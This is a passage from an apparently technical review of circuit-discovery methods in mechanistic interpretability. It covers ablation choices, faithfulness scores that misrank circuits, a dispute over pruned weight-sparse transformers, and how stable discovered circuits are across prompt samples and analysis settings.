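Searching with matched prompts gave much higher faithfulness scores. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search and the measurement used similar interventions. Matched prompts did slightly worse on the planted circuit test, which does not depend on a faithfulness score. The differences on that test are small and come from a single model, but they provide no evidence that searching with matched prompts finds more accurate circuits.

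### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that no circuit is correct for a set of prompts until someone has specified the ablation. The argument runs as follows:

1. A circuit has to do the task after the researcher ablates its complement.
2. Ablation leaves some information in the complement. Zeros leave none, but a value from another prompt keeps whatever the two prompts have in common.
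3. The circuit has to supply only the information that the complement no longer provides.
4. Two ablations can therefore require different circuits, even for the same model and prompts.

On IOI, zero ablation would require the circuit to include the mechanism that predicts that a name should come next. Mean ablation over prompts of the same form preserves this information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. The choice of prompts also matters, because mean ablation over ordinary web text would erase most of this information.

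Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about corrupted prompts. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore specifies a corrupted prompt for each clean one. This makes scores comparable within the benchmark, but the chosen prompts may not define the most useful task.

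The argument is sound for the X-Proportion model, but it does not explain all the variation in scores on IOI. When an edge circuit is tested by ablating nodes, the test does not match the claim, and Miller and colleagues say that it should. Mean and resample ablation also do not define different tasks when both draw on the same three-name prompts, because both preserve what those prompts share. The difference in their scores must therefore come from something else, such as the misleading names that resampling introduces.

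One reply is that researchers should keep the measure but state their claims more precisely. Miller and colleagues themselves take this view, asking researchers to describe their procedure exactly and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. A claim such as "these edges are enough to choose between the names when every other edge carries a signal from a three-name prompt" is narrow, but it can be tested and could be true.

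*Circuit Condensation* (2026) follows this advice. It trains models further so that a behaviour relies on fewer edges, and it compares circuit sizes using resample ablation throughout. It explicitly does not claim that the circuits would work with everything else set to zero. This qualification is needed because two of its Docstring circuits, from Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation, although a third, from Llama-3.2-1B, kept 0.92. The paper suggests that circuits become more sensitive as the ablation removes more of the model's edges, which would make the smallest circuits the least robust.

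Some conclusions hold when the ablation changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied whether circuits in five models are specific to their tasks and reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked backup heads by comparing each head's effect with and without the name movers. The ranking stayed stable when they recalculated it with zeros, means, resampled values and random values of a similar size. In contrast, the score for ranking heads by a single ablation ranged from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means. Gong and colleagues used the same replacement value with and without the name movers, so any peculiarity of that value could have cancelled out.

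Repeating an experiment with another ablation is not always conclusive. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common tokens, then measured how much the edges unique to each group's circuit improved accuracy. Under resampling, these edges improved accuracy by 0.016 to 0.029 more on their own group's prompts than on the other group's. Under zero ablation, the gap was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models, so the paper attributes the original gap to resampling.

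The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks, because a second ablation is a useful check only if the model still works well enough to show a difference. In the three largest models, zero ablation did so much damage that adding the edges improved accuracy by no more than 0.004, leaving almost no room for a gap. Under mean ablation, the gap in those models was roughly 0.05 to 0.07, which was larger than under resampling but not statistically significant.

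Even when papers state their claims precisely, their faithfulness scores don't show which paper found the most faithful circuits if they use different ablations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) mean-ablates everything outside the circuit and rescales the score so that 0 corresponds to a fully ablated model. Li and Subramani's main results use zero ablation, and *Circuit Condensation* uses corrupted prompts.

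### Proposals for a principled replacement

In causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, the explanation determines the replacement. The researcher states what each part of the circuit does, then replaces its value with one from another prompt that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a node supposedly detects only whether a number is even, its value on one even number should work just as well for another. The method applies these replacements to both the circuit and the components outside it, so it tests the explanation as well as the choice of components.

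Miller and colleagues call this approach rigorous but often intractable, because it separates every path through the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation instead and acknowledges that this is a weaker test. By the standards of causal scrubbing, its circuits are not fully faithful. The paper also lists known objections to mean ablation, including that it can put the model into an unnatural state and remove variation the model depends on. It argues that the loss from using means is still acceptable, and that mean ablation leads to more complete circuits than activation patching.

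Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways that replacing a component's value can harm the model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, and the effect of that deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head that should signal "Mary" might signal "Sally" instead, or its new value might conflict with the rest of the model and put later components into states that never occurred in training.

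To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),M(x)\big)$$

$M_a(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ when the component always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from the ordinary output, for instance with the KL divergence. Gradient descent adjusts the constant $a$, starting from the mean. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which prompt the model is reading.

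No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. For example, if one constant gives a loss of 0.2 and another gives 0.6, picking between them at random with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.4, which is worse than always using the first. The same reasoning applies to zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a randomly chosen prompt, but not to matched corrupted prompts, which depend on the clean prompt and may contain useful information about it.

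Li and Janson compared the methods on individual heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as random resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They attribute all of the extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage in a typical ablation experiment is unrelated to the information the component carries.

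The ablation method also changes the evaluation of published circuits. Li and Janson searched for 1,000-edge IOI circuits under each ablation. The best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random resampling. They then compared the hand-built circuits with the best ones their search found.

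| Ablation | IOI: possible reduction in KL divergence | Greater-Than: possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
| optimal (circuits of the same size) | 29% | 42% |
| other methods (smaller circuits) | 84–85% | 70–84% |

Smaller circuits match the model far better than the hand-built ones under the older ablation methods, but under optimal ablation the hand-built circuits look close to the best possible for their size. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, because the hand-built circuits were built from a detailed understanding of the model and so probably contain the important parts. This reasoning is partly circular, since a faithfulness test is supposed to help measure the quality of those circuits.

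Optimal ablation also replaces the components outside the circuit with the constants most favorable to it. These constants are the same for every prompt, so they cannot supply "Mary" on one and "John" on another, but they could make names more likely in general or correct a consistent bias in the circuit's output. The faithfulness score would then credit the circuit with the constants' effects. Certified patching robustness errs toward being too strict, because it requires a circuit to stay faithful for every replacement value in a range.

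The argument about tasks also applies to this method. The best constants for IOI prompts would probably encode that a name comes next, just as the mean over those prompts does, so the circuit would not need to include the mechanism that determines this. Optimising over web text would give different constants and perhaps a different circuit.

Optimised constants are also harder to use in practice. The best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit, so ACDC would have to retrain them for every circuit it considers. Li and Janson's own search avoids this by learning the constants and the circuit together. Mueller and colleagues found this impractical for their benchmark and instead trained the constants separately before running EAP. Their comparison, in which optimised constants did no better than means, therefore did not fully test the method.

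## When a better faithfulness score picks a worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between rival circuits, even though it depends on the ablation method. The main alternative was overlap, which measures how much a circuit has in common with one that researchers found by hand. Faithfulness is the better guide, but recent experiments show that the worse circuit can score higher on it.

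### The case against overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges (or nodes) two circuits share divided by the number found in either. It counts every edge equally, although some matter far more than others. Suppose a task depends on a chain of ten edges and a search finds nine of them. The overlap is 0.9, but if the missing edge is the one that carries the prompt into the chain, the circuit can't do the task at all.

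Hanna and colleagues found this problem in 2024 when they compared EAP with EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both methods found circuits whose nodes overlapped heavily with those of the hand-built circuits, but EAP's circuits were clearly less faithful on four of the six tasks. The worst case was subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the task requires.

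They also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks to test whether overlap indicates a shared mechanism. Across task pairs, node overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.87), largely because circuits with almost no overlap always fail on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap was much less informative. One task is to name a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), and another is to name the country of a capital city. The circuits for these tasks had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, where 1 would match the capitals circuit, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Node overlap can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

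Hanna and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure faithfulness, but one of their results made them cautious. On the category task, one version of EAP-IG found a more faithful circuit than any built from real patching results, which EAP-IG only approximates. They suspected that this circuit scored well because it left out heads that make the right answer less likely.

### Context distortion and misranking

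In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues make a more general objection. Ablating the components outside a circuit changes the inputs to those inside it, so they no longer compute what they compute in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. A circuit may then score well because it still produces the model's output from the altered inputs, even if another circuit is closer to what the intact model does.

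Suppose an MLP in the circuit responds only when its total input exceeds 2.5. In the intact model, a component outside the circuit always supplies 2, and the circuit adds 1 when the answer is "Mary", so the MLP responds. Zero ablation removes the 2, so the MLP never responds. A different circuit, built on a minor route with no threshold, would then score higher, even though the model relies mainly on the MLP.

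To test whether this happens, Geng and colleagues compare pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They say that faithfulness misranks a pair if

$$Q(B)>Q(W)\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(W)>F(B)$$

$B$ is the better circuit and $W$ the worse one. $F$ is the faithfulness score, here the average KL divergence from the model with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. $Q$ measures behaviour on separate test prompts. It is the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ instead counts how often the circuit names a later year.)

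The study covers 14 tasks. Four have circuits that researchers found in trained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym, in which GPT-2 small spells out the initials of a phrase. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain a known circuit. For each task, Geng and colleagues swapped some of the existing circuit's components for components outside it. They swapped between one component and 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions at each level. They measured $F$ on 100 prompts and $Q$ on another 100. $F$ used resample, mean or zero ablation, while $Q$ always used resampling.

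The table shows how often the worse of two altered circuits scored better on $F$ in the four trained-model tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, from choosing by $F$ in those cases.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
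| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of the pairs, apart from ties, so zero ablation did no better than chance on Greater-Than. Resampling misranked a much smaller share, but many of the pairs were easy to rank because one circuit was nearly intact and the other had most of its components replaced. Among circuits with only one component swapped, resampling misranked between 11% and 26% of pairs.

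### Misranking among circuits that search methods find

Researchers rarely choose between randomly altered circuits, so Geng and colleagues ran four search methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep) 30 times on each task. They cut every circuit they found to the size of the existing one and compared circuits from the same method with each other. These are the rates for the four trained-model tasks, again with the average loss in $Q$.

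| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Misranking is more common here than among the altered circuits, but the misranked circuits usually differ less in performance, probably because circuits from the same method tend to perform alike. EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than, for instance, averaged 99.7% on $Q$, so they differed little. A researcher who picked a circuit by its faithfulness under resampling would often pick the worse one, but it would seldom be much worse.

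Changing the formula for faithfulness doesn't solve the problem. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of these pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probabilities 17.6%. Across all three kinds of ablation, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, although the loss reached five percentage points in only 144 of them.

### Whether the yardstick is better than the score

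These results count against faithfulness only if $Q$ is a better guide to which circuit is right. Geng and colleagues defend $Q$ by noting that the existing circuits score at least 97% on all ten InterpBench tasks and 99% on IOI, and that $Q$ generally falls as they replace more of a circuit. For example, the average for IOI drops from 99% to 66% when they replace a fifth of the edges. The defence is weaker for Docstring, where the published circuit scores only 34% and several search methods find circuits that score higher.

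$Q$ is measured under resampling, which also distorts the context. When zero ablation and $Q$ disagree, the reason may only be that zeros and resampled values favour different circuits. Such a disagreement is not an error if, as Miller and colleagues argue, the ablation determines the task. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that the two ablations rank circuits very differently, but not that zero ablation is the one that is wrong.

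Under resampling, $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of replacement, so a circuit that works well with the replaced signals should do better on both. The rankings could still differ for two other reasons. One is that KL divergence compares whole probability distributions, while $Q$ usually compares only the top answers. In this invented example, the model gives the two names in an IOI prompt almost equal probability.

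| | "Mary" | "John" | Same top answer as the model? | KL divergence (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.52 | 0.48 | | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes | 0.47 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | no | 0.002 |

$Q$ prefers circuit 1, but most people would say that circuit 2 is closer to the model. In some of the pairs counted as misranked, the fault could likewise lie in $Q$ rather than in the faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ near such a tie, but reply that this matters only if following the score leads to a substantial loss of behaviour.

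The other possibility is chance, since $F$ and $Q$ come from different samples of 100 prompts. Suppose two circuits would agree with the model on 98% and 97% of an unlimited supply of prompts. If they err independently, the worse one will do better on a sample of 100 about a quarter of the time. The published rates include every difference in $Q$, however small, and half of the misranked pairs of altered circuits under resampling differed by one percentage point or less. Of the 2,879 misranked pairs on the four trained-model tasks, 333 differed by at least five points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

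InterpBench provides the strongest evidence, because the right circuit is known. In one of its models, the known circuit agrees with the model 99.9% of the time. When Geng and colleagues replaced three quarters of its edges, the altered circuits agreed only 11% of the time on average. Under zero ablation, all 30 altered circuits nevertheless got a better faithfulness score than the known circuit, though none did under resampling or mean ablation. This is probably because zeros make the known circuit confidently wrong, which KL divergence penalises heavily, while the altered circuits' outputs are less confident.

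The case against using zero ablation to choose circuits is therefore strong, but the case against resampling is much weaker because many of its errors are small enough to come from noise or from the difference between the two measures.

### Restoring the original context

Geng and colleagues also tested whether context distortion causes misranking. From the circuits the search methods had found, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a difference in $Q$ of at least half a percentage point. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of these outside connections, starting with most of them and working down to about 5%. A selection counted as a success only if it gave the better circuit the better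 faithfulness score on both sets of prompts.

They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the connections was enough, typically the inputs of a single component.

The result shows that a small change in context can decide which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original error, because the search had many chances to succeed. If each selection had an independent 10% chance of reversing the ranking by luck, at least one of 50 would do so 99.5% of the time. Checking the result on test prompts rules out selections that work only on the validation prompts, but not this kind of luck. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

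The restored signals may also carry information about the answer that neither circuit can compute. Geng and colleagues accept this and offer restoration as a diagnosis, not a new score. They suggest that future methods record which outside signals a circuit depends on and test whether the sources of those signals belong in the circuit. In the example of the MLP with a threshold, one could argue that the component supplying the constant 2 is part of the mechanism. The circuit would then be incomplete, and its low score would be correct.

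### The dispute over weight-sparse models

Directly optimising a score during a circuit search creates more opportunity to exploit the score's weaknesses than using it only to compare finished circuits. The clearest example comes from a dispute over models designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes its role easier to trace.

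To find a circuit for a task, they learned which nodes to keep by minimising a combination of the circuit's size and its loss on the task. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. Their usual target of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86. This objective rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the model. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuits preserved task performance, while ablating the circuits themselves badly damaged it.

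Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look interpretable. But earlier studies had found that similar pruning could make even networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks, so he suspected that pruning might create a mechanism instead of finding one. He reports four kinds of evidence for this.

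In the normal task, the model completes "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. Drori made a nonsense version by changing the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the normal task. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but it does need to tell male names from female ones, so the circuit may contain a real gender detector with an invented connection to the output.

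In the intact model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name. The circuit for the pronoun task includes this head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so there it attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its only remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and barely at all to other words. Anyone who studied the circuit would miss the step in which the model locates the name.

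Some nodes do a different job in the circuit than in the full model. In the circuit for punctuation, one node is negative on questions and near zero elsewhere, and the circuit uses it to choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the intact model, the node's value at the end of a sentence cannot be used to tell whether the sentence is a question.

**Different behaviour on new prompts.** Drori also used a version of IOI in which the model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun that matches the first name. Every pruning prompt paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The intact model is right 81% of the time on such prompts, so it can't be relying on the second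 rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

Drori traces part of the problem to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. Suppose the stream in the intact model has size 10, of which 5 points towards the right answer. Normalisation turns that 5 into 0.5. In a pruned circuit whose stream has size 1, a contribution of 0.5 has the same effect, so the circuit needs only a tenth of the original evidence. Pruning can benefit from this form of context distortion. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the intact model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller one, so rescaling doesn't fully explain the problem.

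### How far the criticism reaches

Drori did not test OpenAI's own circuits, and he used a different ablation method, which may matter. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, while Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. A commenter on his post, apparently one of the original authors, was surprised because their own experiments had generally found the opposite. The commenter praised the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning, and did not dispute the main conclusion. Drori concedes that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes.

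Gao and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on the pruning score. One of their circuits tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The intact model makes this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. An artifact of pruning would be unlikely to predict a new error in the whole model. This result supports one circuit, which the researchers chose partly because it looked simple, but does not show that the others are equally sound.

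Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids task-specific pruning by trying to explain single weights. It examines one of OpenAI's models and two of Drori's, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

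Another commenter on Drori's post proposed a stricter way to prune. Ablating a large, fixed set of nodes lets the search pick nodes whose ablations cancel out each other's effects. The commenter would instead let an adversary try to maximize the loss by choosing which of the unwanted nodes to ablate. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation would then fail. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

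A simpler check, which Drori used, is to run the circuit and the intact model on the same prompts and compare the values of the nodes they share. This can reveal changes in a node's role that don't show in the output, but some change is inevitable when most of the model is missing. Drori also counted how many of the model's 20 most important nodes each circuit contained, and every circuit he examined scored poorly. He was reluctant to trust this measure because many of the missing nodes seemed mainly to keep other signals in their normal range.

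## Whether repeated analyses find the same circuit

The tests described so far apply to a circuit that has already been found. But the search for a circuit depends on a sample of prompts and on many settings, so a second researcher studying the same behaviour in the same model might find different edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a discovered circuit is an estimate which, like the result of an opinion poll, would differ somewhat with another sample, and that researchers should report how much it varies.

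### How small differences produce different circuits

A search first scores every edge on every prompt. The exact score of an edge $e$ is the change in the model's output when that edge alone carries its value from the corrupted prompt:

$$S_e(x,x')=Y(x;\,e\leftarrow x')-Y(x)$$

$Y$ is the task score, such as the logit difference, $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one. An edge may matter more on some prompts than on others, so its score varies. The researcher wants the average over every possible prompt for the task, but she has only $n$ of them and uses

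$$\hat\mu_e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_e(x_i,x'_i)$$

When a researcher averages an edge's scores over $n$ prompts, the average is typically off by about $\sigma_e/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the scores across prompts. She then ranks the edges and keeps those above a cut-off, so small errors can change which edges are in the circuit. In an invented example, two researchers use different samples of prompts, and each keeps the top four edges.

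| Edge | Average score, sample 1 | Kept? | Average score, sample 2 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| B | 0.71 | yes | 0.73 | yes |
| C | 0.52 | yes | 0.48 | no |
| D | 0.50 | yes | 0.49 | no |
| E | 0.49 | no | 0.51 | yes |
| F | 0.47 | no | 0.50 | yes |

No score differs by more than 0.04, but the circuits share only two of the six edges found across them, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. Some searches then delete any edge that no longer lies on a complete route from input to output, so losing one edge at the cut-off can remove several others.

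Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI and Greater-Than prompt to find out how much of the variation comes from the model itself. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they used EAP's estimates instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

An edge's score can vary widely between prompts even when its average is estimated precisely. An average over 100 prompts is typically off by 5% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and by 10% if it equals the mean. Errors of this size change the circuit mainly when many edges have similar scores near the cut-off. Adding prompts would shrink these errors but would not remove any error that EAP makes consistently, so two researchers with large datasets could agree on the same wrong edges.

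### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much whole circuits vary. They made 100 datasets by bootstrapping, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and averaged the overlap between every pair of circuits. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts and using new datasets from the same generator. The models were GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and the tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement.

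The overlap averaged 0.56 with the bootstrap, 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases. The table gives separate results for the bootstrap and new datasets. It also gives the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's (lower is better).

| Task | Model | Overlap: bootstrap | Overlap: new datasets | Error: bootstrap | Error: new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
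| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Subject–verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Subject–verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Subject–verb | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

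The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data, but actual new data surprisingly produced much less variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But the error of Llama's IOI circuits also fell from 0.66 to 0.15, which suggests the two experiments differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets. The bootstrap figure may therefore overstate how much circuits vary in a larger study.

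The perfect overlap in GPT-2 small is also less impressive than it looks, because that circuit has only one edge. Several of the Llama circuits give different outputs from the full model on most prompts, so a researcher who checked their faithfulness would have rejected them anyway.

The same problem affects the comparison of search settings. In Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven versions of the search on each task, varying how it estimated, averaged and ablated. On IOI, one version's circuit had an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit of the seven. But five of the seven circuits, with between 3 and 12 edges, had exactly the same error of 0.69, so apparently it made little difference which edges they contained.

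### Making the scores less noisy

One way to get more stable circuits is to improve the scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG combines gradients. EAP-IG gives the same weight to the gradient at each of its $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, even if the edge's signal hardly changes during some of them. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient $g_k$ by the change in the signal $a$ during that step:

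$$\text{EAP-IG}=\frac{a^{K}-a^{0}}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\qquad\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^{k})$$

Wu and colleagues give an example with two edges whose effects on the output simply add up. It can be written as three steps.

| | Change in signal at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
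| Edge 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EAP-IG ranks edge 1 higher although edge 2 has the larger effect. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which does not change their order.) Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects add up in this way. Components in a real transformer also interact, so the proof does not guarantee that CEAP ranks edges correctly in one.

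To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. Across four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But they were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues suggest that ablating the edges outside the circuit changes the signals so much that CEAP's advantage in scoring is lost.

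### Why more edges can make a single prompt look worse

Studying each prompt separately would avoid the need to average, but the results for one prompt can be very erratic. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right|$$

where $Q_M$ is the change in the model's score from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and $Q_C$ is the same change for the circuit. Zero is best. On one subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, $U$ was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as they added more.

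For example, suppose four edges contribute +2.0, −1.9, +1.0 and −1.0 to the score, so the model's total is 0.1.

| Edges in the circuit | Circuit's total | $U$ (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 4 (the whole model) | 0.1 | 0 |

The two-edge circuit matches the model perfectly only because the missing contributions happen to cancel. Adding one of the missing edges makes the match worse until the edge that offsets it is added too, even though both are part of the mechanism. On another prompt the missing edges might not cancel, so an average over many prompts better shows whether the circuit behaves like the model. For single prompts, Wu and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" score, which is the worst value of $U$ at the current circuit size or any larger one, and so can't get worse as the circuit grows.

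These scores, like faithfulness percentages, are most extreme when the denominator is tiny. In the experiments, the worst scores came from prompts where the model's own change $Q_M$ was close to zero. Finding a separate circuit for each prompt did not help, so the poor scores were not caused by an averaged circuit suiting some prompts better than others. When $Q_M$ was close to zero, importance was also spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of it.

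Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely harmless. Their conclusion is convincing for a score of 80, but less convincing for the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found on IOI, even excluding the outliers.

### When overlap reflects the comparison method

Overlap can also be misleading if the method of comparison creates it. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* gives an example from two versions of a transformer that chooses the next step in simple logical proofs, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The study picked the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The overlap between the two versions was 0.666, which suggests that they largely use the same heads.

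But many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the program broke ties by the heads' position in a list, so it tended to pick the same heads in both versions. Breaking ties at random lowered the overlap to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

The study also extracted circuits repeatedly from the same version of the model and compared groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse version, however, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so chance could explain most of the agreement there, but the groups' rankings agreed more closely than chance would predict.

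Some conclusions were more stable than the circuits. The study ranked three training methods by the size of the circuits they produced, and repeated extractions gave the same order. This supports a claim about size, but circuits of the same size can contain different components. All of these results come from one artificial task with known rules, and the models are unlike general language models.

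### A preregistered study of seven choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many more settings at once. The study concerns the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be useful evidence in that documentation only if two competent analysts would draw compatible conclusions from the same model. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that favours a particular result.

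The experiment used GPT-2 small on the IOI task and varied seven analysis choices in combination. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations, or specifications, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine statements about where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

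The main result is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

$N$ is the number of usable specifications and $n_c$ is the number that produced statement $c$. The result was 73.2%, where zero would mean complete agreement and the maximum with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement, that the circuit is distributed and in the early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications. The next most common, that the circuit is sparse and in the late layers, came from 28.5%.

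Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts made the same decision about one of the seven choices.

| Choice | Options | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| search objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| threshold for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
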